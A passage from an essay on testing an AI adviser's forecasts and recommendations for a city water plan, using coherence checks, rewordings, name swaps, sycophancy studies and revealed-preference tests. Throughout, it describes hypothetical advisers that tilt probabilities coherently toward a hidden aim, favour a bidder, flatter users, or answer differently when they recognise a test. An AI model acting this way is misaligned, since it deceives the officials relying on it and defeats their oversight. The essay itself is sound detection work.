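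Andrews and Sarkar also measured each model's accuracy with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The fifteen models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, a difference of only about a tenth, while their coherence differed about a hundredfold. The rankings by accuracy and coherence mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. However, the training data of several models may include the dates in the test. A model that reproduced the stocks' actual movements from its training data would be both accurate and coherent, which could account for some of the agreement.

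The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, so their results may not hold for other models. In one, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The two that increased it most were a layman's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a remark about feeling optimistic. Even useful information, such as the company's name, made the answers less coherent, and adding a news headline about the company had a larger effect.

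The model gave identical answers to 95% of the questions in all five repetitions, and averaging the repetitions reduced incoherence only modestly, so random variation between runs wasn't the main cause. Asking all fourteen questions in one message reduced incoherence to about the level that rounding would produce.

Forecasts further into the future were also less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the next-day figure. Those questions were longer and had more conditions, so distance in time may not be the reason. But the experiment shows that a user can run this check today on a forecast whose outcome won't be known for ten years.

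### Why to ask in separate sessions

A user who wants coherent probabilities to plan with should ask for them all together, but should ask for each one in a separate session to test the adviser. In a single conversation, an adviser that knows the rules of probability can make up the first few numbers and calculate the rest from them, so the set will be coherent even if the adviser has no considered view. In separate sessions, it has to arrive at each number afresh, and the numbers will fit together only if it reasons from the same view each time.

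For the water plan, the city could open four sessions with the adviser's memory turned off and ask for one probability in each: high demand, high demand together with a successful plant, lower demand together with a successful plant, and a successful plant overall. Asking about joint events avoids conditional probabilities, so the city can enter the answers directly into the linear program.

Each session needs the same background information. If one includes last month's population figures and another doesn't, their estimates of demand may differ and both be reasonable, so the check is no longer sound. The city should also leave out casual remarks. GPT-OSS-120B's answers shifted when somebody mentioned a phone battery, and a failure caused by such a remark shows a weakness in the model but no fault in the plan.

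### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

No real forecaster is perfectly coherent, so a user has to decide how much incoherence to tolerate. Paleka and colleagues measure it with a different kind of bet. Their imaginary bookmaker starts from the forecaster's probabilities but moves each price as the trader buys or sells, according to a logarithmic rule. The trader's profit is therefore finite without a cap on stakes. If a forecaster gives *a* to an event and *b* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

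−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

On the logarithmic measure, answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite score about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs the same score, 0.05. The logarithmic measure is better suited to rare disasters. A forecaster who gives 0.89 to a dam surviving and 0.01 to it failing has put the risk of failure at both 11% and 1%, which matters more than a disagreement between 50% and 40%.

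Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to language models from 2024, using questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. For each check, they calculated the correlation between the size of a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Condition | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
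|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(P) + Pr(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Pr(P) = Pr(Q) if they mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Pr(P) ≤ Pr(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | Pr(P) + Pr(Q) = Pr(P or Q) + Pr(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | Pr(P and Q) is at most the smaller of Pr(P) and Pr(Q), and at least Pr(P) + Pr(Q) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | Pr(P or Q) is at least the larger of Pr(P) and Pr(Q), and at most Pr(P) + Pr(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
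| But | Pr(P or Q) = Pr(P) + Pr(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) = Pr(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) × Pr(R given P and Q) = Pr(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total probability | Pr(P) = Pr(P given Q) × Pr(Q) + Pr(P given not Q) × Pr(not Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, but negation's correlation had the wrong sign on the news questions. The law of total probability did poorly on both sets. These results depend on the measure, and Paleka and colleagues also used a statistical measure that allows for noise in forecasts based on limited samples. It raises the correlation for total probability on market questions from 0.20 to 0.77, but the correlation on news questions is still 0.06.

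Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks. By the same arithmetic, this forecaster also passes the "consequence", "and-or", "and" and "or" checks. The forecaster fails only the "but" check, where 0.5 would have to equal 0.5 + 0.5, and the two conditional checks, where 0.5 × 0.5 would have to equal 0.5. Those three checks have the highest correlations on the news questions. A check seems to be more informative about accuracy when a forecaster can't pass it by hedging, so a user with time for only a few questions should start with conditional ones.

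Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited range of forecasters, and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. They also generated 900 questions that will resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Forecasts on these questions can be checked for consistency now, but nobody will know until 2028 whether more consistent forecasts are also more accurate over several years.

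### Making forecasts coherent

If incoherent forecasters tend to be inaccurate, making their probabilities coherent might make them more accurate. Dragonevskiy restates a geometric result that guarantees a small gain. Replacing a set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, reduces the total squared error by at least that squared distance, however events turn out.

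*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little this guarantees. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.45 for both. If the candidate loses, this correction reduces the total squared error from 0.410 to 0.405. If the candidate wins by 10%, it reduces the total from 0.610 to 0.605. But only the total is certain to improve. If the true probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it 0.05 too high.

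Paleka and colleagues tried a more elaborate correction. For each question their system received, it generated related questions, put them all to GPT-4o-mini, and returned the answer that a trader exploiting the inconsistencies would have settled on. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the system enforced, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

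Yuan and colleagues did improve both. They began with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and generated related questions for each one. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, and the reasoning behind them, and produce revised probabilities. The training rewarded consistency, staying close to the original forecasts, and accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed some of them and tried several simpler methods.

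| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations: totals that should be 1 | Change in violations: order of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without the forecasts' reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent answers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
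| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts removed every violation but made accuracy 4% worse. The geometric guarantee doesn't apply because the model could choose any coherent answers, including ones further from the truth.

In the trained versions, most of the gain in accuracy came from the evidence in the forecasts' reasoning. Without that reasoning, the reconciler removed nearly as many violations but lost most of the gain. Removing the reward for consistency made no measurable difference to accuracy, since the gap between 9.7% and 9.3% could easily be chance. Consistency is still worth having because a planner can't use numbers that contradict each other.

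Training for accuracy doesn't reliably produce consistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, rewarding correct answers and realistic confidence but not consistency. The training made the 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones. On the questions that resolve by 2028, its average violation fell by 15% on the betting measure and 4% on the statistical one. (The main text of the paper gives 44% and 19%, but the check-by-check results don't support those figures.) Violations of the negation rule rose by 46%. Violations on the double conditional check, one of the best predictors of accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' experiments, hardly changed.

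In a small experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a model to resist Dutch books without rewarding it for accuracy on the statements it was betting on. In two of the four runs, the model's probabilities became coherent but stopped tracking the truth. When this happened, the model either gave every statement a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

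### The tilted plan passes

To serve its own aim, an adviser only needs to give coherent probabilities that are wrong about one thing. In the water plan, it could take the honest probabilities of the four possible outcomes, multiply the two for high demand by 1.5, and multiply the other two by 2/3.

| Outcome | Honest | Multiplier | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand, plant succeeds | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
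| High demand, plant fails | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Lower demand, plant succeeds | 0.18 | 2/3 | 0.12 |
| Lower demand, plant fails | 0.42 | 2/3 | 0.28 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

In the tilted column, high demand has a probability of 0.6, the plant has an overall chance of success of 0.60, and the conditional figures of 0.8 and 0.3 are unchanged. These figures form a valid probability distribution, so by de Finetti's theorem no Dutch book exists against them. The largest guaranteed profit from betting against them is zero, the same as for the honest advice.

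Asking more questions doesn't help. If the city split each outcome by population, rainfall or the price of electricity until there were thousands, the adviser could use the same two multipliers and the probabilities would still add up to 1, because 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1. If it took all its answers from the tilted distribution, they would all be consistent with each other.

Separate sessions make this harder, since the adviser has to apply the same tilt each time without seeing its other answers. A weak model might not manage it, but the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's tests was, on average, within 0.002 of a coherent set of answers. The tilt in the water plan is 0.20, a hundred times as large. An adviser that coherent could apply the whole tilt and still give almost consistent answers. The remaining inconsistency will shrink as models become more coherent.

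The correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy gives the city little reassurance. Nobody had given the fifteen models a reason to mislead, so the differences between them came mostly from ability, which improves both coherence and accuracy. An adviser with a different aim can use its ability to stay coherent while choosing where to be wrong, just as an embezzler makes sure the accounts add up.

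The correlations also describe averages over many questions, but the adviser has to misreport only one probability. If the true probability of high demand is 0.4, answering 0.6 raises the expected squared error on that question from 0.24 to 0.28. If the adviser answers 99 other questions honestly, its expected Brier score over all hundred rises by 0.0004. The gap between the best and worst of Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models was about 0.019, nearly fifty times as large. The adviser could therefore have one of the best records of any forecaster and still mislead the city on the forecast that the plan depends on.

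### How anchors narrow the range of coherent answers

Coherence usually allows an adviser a range of answers. Suppose it has given 0.6 for high demand and 0.8 for the plant succeeding under high demand. The probability of both is then 0.48. Lower demand has a probability of 0.4, and the plant's chance of success in that case could be anything from 0 to 1. Any overall chance of success from 0.48 to 0.88 is therefore coherent. Leak repair, at 0.55, falls inside this range, so these two answers don't determine which plan the adviser should prefer.

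A user can find such a range for any question by solving two linear programs, which find the lowest and highest probabilities the new event could have among all distributions that match the answers so far. The adviser can give any answer within the range, but an answer outside it is incoherent. Dragonevskiy describes this method, which goes back to Peter Walley's 1991 work on imprecise probabilities.

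If the adviser adds that the plant has a 0.3 chance of success under lower demand, the range shrinks to a single value, 0.60, but this only tests whether the adviser's figures are consistent with each other. To test the forecast itself, the city needs to add an anchor as another constraint in the linear programs.

The choice of anchor matters because an anchor can narrow the range without correcting a tilted forecast. Suppose the records of other cities show that plants like this one succeed under lower demand between 20% and 40% of the time. The range for overall success then narrows from 0.48–0.88 to 0.56–0.64, a fifth of its former width. All of it lies above 0.55, so desalination still looks better. The tilt remains because the calculation still uses the adviser's 0.6 for demand.

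Now suppose the national statistics office puts the chance of rapid population growth at 40%. The water company's engineers know how much consumption per person can change, and they put the chance of high demand without such growth at no more than 10%. Even if rapid growth always led to high demand, the probability of high demand could not exceed

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The honest forecast of 0.4 is below this ceiling of 0.46, but the tilted forecast of 0.6 exceeds it. The ceiling is also below the switching value of 0.5, so leak repair is the better choice. Desalination succeeds with a probability of at most 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.53.

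The adviser may not be at fault when this check fails, because the statistics office and the engineers are also forecasting and may be wrong. But the failure turns a vague disagreement about the future into a specific one. To defend 0.6, the adviser has to explain which of the two outside figures is wrong, and the city can take that explanation to the people who produced the figure.

The anchors give less protection when they are looser. If the engineers could rule out only probabilities above 20%, the ceiling would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. An answer of 0.6 would still fail the check, but the adviser could answer 0.51, pass, and have the city build the plant.

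## Asking again with the wording, the beneficiary or the priorities changed

If the city has no anchor for the demand forecast, it can still test the adviser by asking a question, changing one thing about it, and asking again in a fresh session. For some changes, the city knows how a good adviser's answer should change, if at all, even though it doesn't know the right answer. Rewording the question should make no difference, and neither should swapping the names on two bids if the names carry no information. If the city gives reliability more weight, the recommended plan should not become less reliable.

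### Rewording a question

People can always argue about whether two sentences mean exactly the same thing. Chess avoids the problem, because the same position can appear on the board in several strictly equivalent ways. Fluri and colleagues used this to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. Leela searches through possible continuations, 400 of them in the main experiment, and rates the position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Four kinds of change should have left the rating the same:

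| Change | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

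Large disagreements were rare. Leela's rating moved by more than a quarter of the whole scale on 0.09% of the 200,000 boards, or about 180. Some of these errors matter in play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let it examine eight times as many continuations, differences above 0.05 after a recommended move fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and those above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Choosing the positions deliberately had a larger effect on how often the testers found differences. They took the boards with the largest discrepancies, altered and recombined them, and repeated this for up to twenty generations. Three runs of this guided search found differences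 above 0.75 on between 0.08% and 0.2% of boards, compared with 0.01% when they had sampled boards at random for a stronger version of Leela.

Fluri and colleagues saw the same effect with a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact changed the verdict only when the model was already nearly undecided. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. A user who can't see inside the model can still reword the part of the question that the recommendation depends on most, which for the water plan is the definition of high demand.

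They also gave two of OpenAI's 2023 models 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.2 as a strong violation.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
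| Bayes' rule: Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse partly because its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of Bayes' rule, so a difference of only 0.04 counted as a strong violation. For the wordings, a strong violation means that two versions of a question received probabilities more than 0.2 apart. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of these violations. Telling the models to put each question into a standard form before answering didn't help.

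Newer models are more consistent on questions with definite answers. On the finance questions that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed the agreement check only about 10% of the time.

### Advice in a simulated crisis

Open-ended advice can vary more. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the US president during a confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. They used software to score how much two answers differed in meaning, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). To calibrate the scale, they altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They counted a score of 0.25 or more as a difference in substance.

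Each of the five models answered the same briefing twenty times, and each model's answers differed by more than rewording could explain. In one pair of answers from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for the time being. The second recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons.

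Shrivastava and colleagues then switched off random sampling for the four OpenAI models and changed only the wording. They wrote two alternatives for every point in the briefing and combined them into twenty equivalent versions. The answers varied less than before, but still more than paraphrases of one answer would.

These scores show that the advice changed, but not that it became contradictory. A president could follow both of GPT-4's recommendations by sending a damaged ship home and giving the others better defences. This is another reason to compare the claims behind the advice instead of the prose.

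### Why a stable aim survives rewording

Suppose the city asks for the probability of high demand in five different wordings, and compares an honest adviser with a tilted one.

| Wording | Honest adviser | Tilted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Median | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The honest adviser looks less reliable because its answers are more spread out. One of them is above the switching value of 0.5, so a city that happened to use the fifth wording would build the plant. Asking several times and taking the median protects the city from this kind of accident. It doesn't correct the tilted adviser, because all five of that adviser's answers favour desalination and so their median does too.

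Asking a question again in different words can only detect whether an adviser's answers depend on the wording. An adviser that answers according to what the question means will pass this check, even if its rule is "take the honest estimate and add 0.2", because rewording doesn't change the meaning. As models get better at understanding questions, they will pass more often, whatever their aims.

### Swapping who gains

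To detect an aim, the city has to change something that the aim depends on. Suppose it suspects that the adviser favours Northwater, a construction company bidding against Halden to build the plant. The city can swap the names on the two bids and change nothing else. An adviser that judges the bids on their merits will keep recommending the same bid, while one that favours Northwater will tend to recommend whichever bid has Northwater's name on it.

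The order of the bids can matter too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that a model with no preference between two options should choose each half the time, unless it is biased towards whichever comes first. So the city should vary the order as well. Here is what it might find from 100 sessions with each version:

| Name on bid 1 | Bid listed first | Sessions recommending bid 1 |
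|---|---|---|
| Northwater | Bid 1 | 90 |
| Northwater | Bid 2 | 80 |
| Halden | Bid 1 | 60 |
| Halden | Bid 2 | 50 |

Averaged over both orders, the adviser recommends bid 1 in 85% of sessions under Northwater's name and 55% under Halden's, a difference of 30 percentage points. Averaged over both names, it recommends bid 1 in 75% of sessions when that bid comes first and 65% when it doesn't, a difference of 10 points. With this many sessions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine points, so the name almost certainly affects the recommendation.

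The effect still might not be a fault. If Northwater has a better record of finishing on time, its name is relevant evidence. To deal with this, the city can put both companies' records in the file and tell the adviser to rely on nothing else. It can also compare the effect with an outside figure, as Trabelsi and colleagues did when they compared the effect of swapping job titles with wage records.

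A swap can also miss a bias if the tester measures the wrong thing. Shrivastava and colleagues replaced the countries in their crisis scenario with colours, and found that most models' answers varied about as much as before. They concluded that bias about particular countries wasn't affecting the inconsistency. But if a model always favoured one country, its answers would all shift in the same direction, and their spread could stay the same. To find such a bias, the tester has to compare what the models recommend with and without the country names.

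### Presenting a dispute from both sides

The beneficiary may also be the person asking. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *ELEPHANT*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was in the wrong. They took 1,591 posts whose writers readers had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged both versions.

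On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B. A single verdict couldn't have shown this, because a model that clears someone most readers would blame may just have unusual standards. *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy test, makes a related criticism of *ELEPHANT*'s other scores, which rate single replies and count warmth as sycophancy.

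The test isn't fully sound, though, because sometimes neither party is in the wrong. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, give a pair in which a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to be angry with their mother for going out without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go. A fair judge might clear both. The evidence also changes between versions, since each party describes the events favourably. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the accounts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared in them, GPT-4o's rate only fell from 40% to 35%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 67% to 68%. Some apparent flattery may therefore be a tendency to believe whichever account the model is given.

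The result also depends on how people reach the model. Klem and Peters gave 1,000 pairs to newer models through both the API and the ordinary chat page. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% on the chat page, while ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the chat page. Klem and Peters had switched off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning, which may have affected its results. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, reports less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. Users should run the check through the same interface and with the same settings they used to get the advice.

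The city can do something similar with its own file. In one session, it presents the file as coming from the department that wants the plant, and in another, as coming from the department that wants to repair leaks. The evidence is the same in both sessions, so the recommendation should be too.

### Choosing what to swap

Each swap tests only one suspicion. If the adviser wants the region to build more power stations, swapping Northwater and Halden won't reveal that, because either company's plant would use the electricity.

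The city could test many possible motives, but each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of twenty swaps has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the city counts only results that luck would produce 0.25% of the time, that chance falls to about 5%, but each swap then needs more sessions.

Some motives are also impossible to swap. A desalination plant uses a lot of electricity, and the city can't change that while keeping the merits of the plan the same. But it can change what depends on the adviser's estimate. In one session, the city says it is choosing between desalination and leak repair. In another, it says it has ruled out a plant and is deciding whether to sell water to a neighbouring town. High demand is now a reason to keep the water, and an adviser that wants a plant gains nothing by exaggerating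 demand. If the adviser's estimate is 0.6 in the first session and 0.4 in the second, the city has strong evidence of a tilt.

This check is sound only if the decision doesn't affect demand. A new plant might encourage people to use more water, and then the two estimates should differ. Fluri and colleagues warn that their method does not cover predictions that influence their own outcomes. The city can avoid most of this problem by asking in both sessions what demand would be if nobody built a plant. An adviser that answers 0.6 every time will still pass the check.

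### Changing the priorities

The changes described so far should leave the answer the same. Other changes may move it, but only in one direction. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and asked again after making each criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, an error that people can recognize without knowing the right bail decision.

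Long-term advice has a similar rule. Suppose the council scores each plan out of ten for reliability and for affordability, and gives the adviser a weight for each. Let *a* be the scores of the plan that the adviser recommends at weights *w*, and *b* the scores of the plan it recommends at weights *v*. If both recommendations are best for their weights, then

*w*·*a* ≥ *w*·*b* and *v*·*b* ≥ *v*·*a*.

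Adding the two and rearranging gives

(*v* − *w*)·(*b* − *a*) ≥ 0.

If the council raises only the weight on reliability, the new plan must therefore be at least as reliable as the old one.

An adviser with its own aim can obey this rule perfectly. Suppose it secretly adds a fixed bonus to each plan according to how well the plan serves that aim. When we add the inequalities, each plan's bonus appears once on each side, so the bonuses cancel and the rule still holds. As the priorities change, the advice still shifts in the right direction, but it switches from one plan to another at the wrong point.

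For example, suppose leak repair scores 6 for reliability and 8 for affordability, while desalination scores 9 and 4. The two weights add up to 1, and the adviser secretly adds one point to desalination.

| Weight on reliability | Leak repair | Desalination | Desalination with the secret bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Both an honest adviser and this one recommend leak repair at a weight of 0.3 and desalination at 0.7. The honest adviser switches at 4/7, or about 0.57, and the other at 3/7, or about 0.43. The council can find the switch by asking at many weights, then compare it with the 0.57 it calculates from the scores. This exposes the bonus, as long as the council supplied the scores. If the adviser supplied them, it could give desalination a higher reliability score and switch at exactly the weight calculated from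 those scores.

### Revealed preference

The user often can't state weights or scores. Economists deal with this by inferring what people want from what they choose at different prices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this method on AI systems.

Suppose the city has £20 million to divide between renewing pipes and adding storage, and asks the adviser how to divide it at two sets of prices. In question A, a kilometre of pipe costs £1 million and a unit of storage costs £2 million. In question B, the prices are the other way round. Here are the answers of three possible advisers, each of which spends the whole budget:

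| | Erratic adviser | Even-handed adviser | Storage-loving adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 4 km, 8 units | 10 km, 5 units | 4 km, 8 units |
| Question B | 8 km, 4 units | 5 km, 10 units | 2 km, 16 units |

In question A, the erratic adviser could have recommended its answer to question B for 8 × 1 + 4 × 2 = £16 million, leaving £4 million unspent. It chose something else, so it must prefer the answer it gave to question A. In question B, its answer to question A would have cost 4 × 2 + 8 × 1 = £16 million, so by the same reasoning it must prefer the answer it gave to question B. No fixed set of priorities can explain both choices.

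The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* extends this to any number of goods and questions. Write *x*ₜ for the combination of goods that the adviser recommends at prices *p*ₜ. If another recommendation *x*ₛ would have cost no more at those prices, then *x*ₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to *x*ₛ. Comparisons can also be chained, so if *x*₁ is directly revealed preferred to *x*₂, and *x*₂ to *x*₃, then *x*₁ is *revealed preferred* to *x*₃. The axiom requires that whenever *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ, *x*ₜ costs at least as much as *x*ₛ at prices *p*ₛ.

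Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom exactly when some continuous utility function, in which more of each good is better, would lead to all of them. An equivalent condition is that there are numbers *u*ₜ and λₜ > 0 such that, for every pair of questions,

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

These numbers are a certificate that the choices are consistent. For the storage-loving adviser, the conditions are *u*_B − *u*_A ≤ 14λ_A and *u*_A − *u*_B ≤ −4λ_B. Both hold when *u*_A = 0, *u*_B = 5 and λ_A = λ_B = 1. For the erratic adviser, the right-hand sides are −4λ_A and −4λ_B. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≤ −4(λ_A + λ_B), which is impossible.

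The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious a violation is. It is the largest number, up to 1, by which the tester can multiply every budget and leave no contradiction. For the erratic adviser it is 16/20, or 0.8. Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 despite a violation if an alternative costs exactly as much as the budget. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties almost impossible.

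Two questions make a very weak test. An adviser that splits the budget at random breaks the axiom here only if it spends at most a third on pipes in question A and at least two thirds in question B. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so it passes eight times out of nine. It would pass thirty such pairs only about 3% of the time, and an AI adviser, unlike a human subject, can easily answer hundreds.

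Language models already did well on small versions of this test in 2023. According to Andrews's review, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems in four areas, and its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each, better than people's in comparable experiments. The problems had only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the test could have missed some inconsistencies. Andrews also cites later work by Wen, which found that giving a model a role, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made it much less consistent. A user should therefore keep the adviser in one role throughout.

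Asking about actual prices and budgets also helps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the theory assumes a single agent with explicit budgets, while tests of language models often treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. Violations are much harder to interpret in those tests.

### Comparing the adviser's priorities with the user's

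Passing shows that some objective fits the choices, but that objective need not be the city's. Suppose the city values pipes and storage equally, and ranks plans by multiplying the two amounts. The even-handed adviser's answers each score 50. The storage-loving adviser's answers each score 32 (4 × 8 and 2 × 16). The city could have reached 32 with only £16 million, by buying 8 km and 4 units in question A, so this advice wastes the equivalent of £4 million. The erratic adviser's answers also score 32 and waste just as much, but only the erratic adviser fails the axiom.

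Andrews stresses that his tests show only whether an adviser's choices fit together, and that the user has to judge separately whether the objective behind them is a good one. He cites a 2025 finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models mostly behave as if they have consistent preferences, but that some of those preferences are undesirable.

The city can still judge the adviser's choices by comparing them with its own priorities. The adviser that favors storage spends 80% of the budget on storage at both sets of prices, while the city's own ranking implies 50%. Officials who can't put a number on their priorities can answer a few of the budget questions themselves before they see the adviser's answers.

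A difference between the answers doesn't prove that the adviser has another aim, because the adviser may believe that storage works better than the city thinks. The questions should therefore state what each kilometre and each unit will achieve, so that the adviser can't use a disputed fact to explain its choice.

Andrews also describes a test for choices under uncertainty, based on a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. It checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money fit all of an adviser's bets. For the water plan, the city could offer one ticket that pays £1 if demand is high and another that pays £1 if it isn't. It would ask the adviser to divide a budget between them at various prices. An adviser that dislikes risk buys equal numbers of both when the prices are in proportion to its probabilities. If it does so when the high-demand ticket is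 £0.40 and the other is £0.60, it is acting on a 0.4 probability of high demand. The test uses only the bets, so an adviser that bet consistently on any one probability would pass, even if it had stated a different one. The city can then compare the probability behind the bets with the stated one. This would expose an adviser that stated 0.6 and bet on 0.4, but not one that used 0.6 for both. Andrews found no study that had run the test on a language model.

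### An adviser that recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that the adviser treats test questions like real ones. An adviser that favors storage could split the money evenly between pipes and storage in an obvious test, then put 80% into storage in the actual plan, so the test would have misled the city about the adviser's priorities.

The city can make this harder by asking only questions whose answers it might use. If the council has not yet settled the budget or received final prices, it can ask for a plan under each of twenty realistic combinations and commit to following the plan for whichever combination turns out to apply. If all twenty are equally likely, an adviser that serves its own aim in two of the plans has a 10% chance of benefiting. To be certain of benefiting, it has to serve that aim in all twenty, and then the pattern of its answers reveals its priorities.

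The city can remove the companies' names from the bids before the adviser sees them. The adviser then can't favour a particular company unless it recognises the bid from its technical details.

The main decision is much harder to disguise. The city will choose only once between desalination and leak repair, and the real request will come with engineering reports, correspondence and a deadline. A convincing imitation would need all of these, and an adviser more capable than the city's staff may notice small mistakes that the staff would miss.

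## Checking a research conclusion against its own data and against replicated results

An adviser that recognises a test can change its answers, but it can't change a study it has already handed over. Suppose the city asks why it should expect high demand for water, and the adviser replies with its own study. The adviser surveyed households in the new suburbs, found that they expect to use more water than households elsewhere, and concluded that demand will rise as the suburbs spread. Nobody can repeat the survey before the council votes, but people can still check whether the study's numbers are consistent with each other and whether its conclusion fits what other researchers have already established.

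### Averages that no data could give

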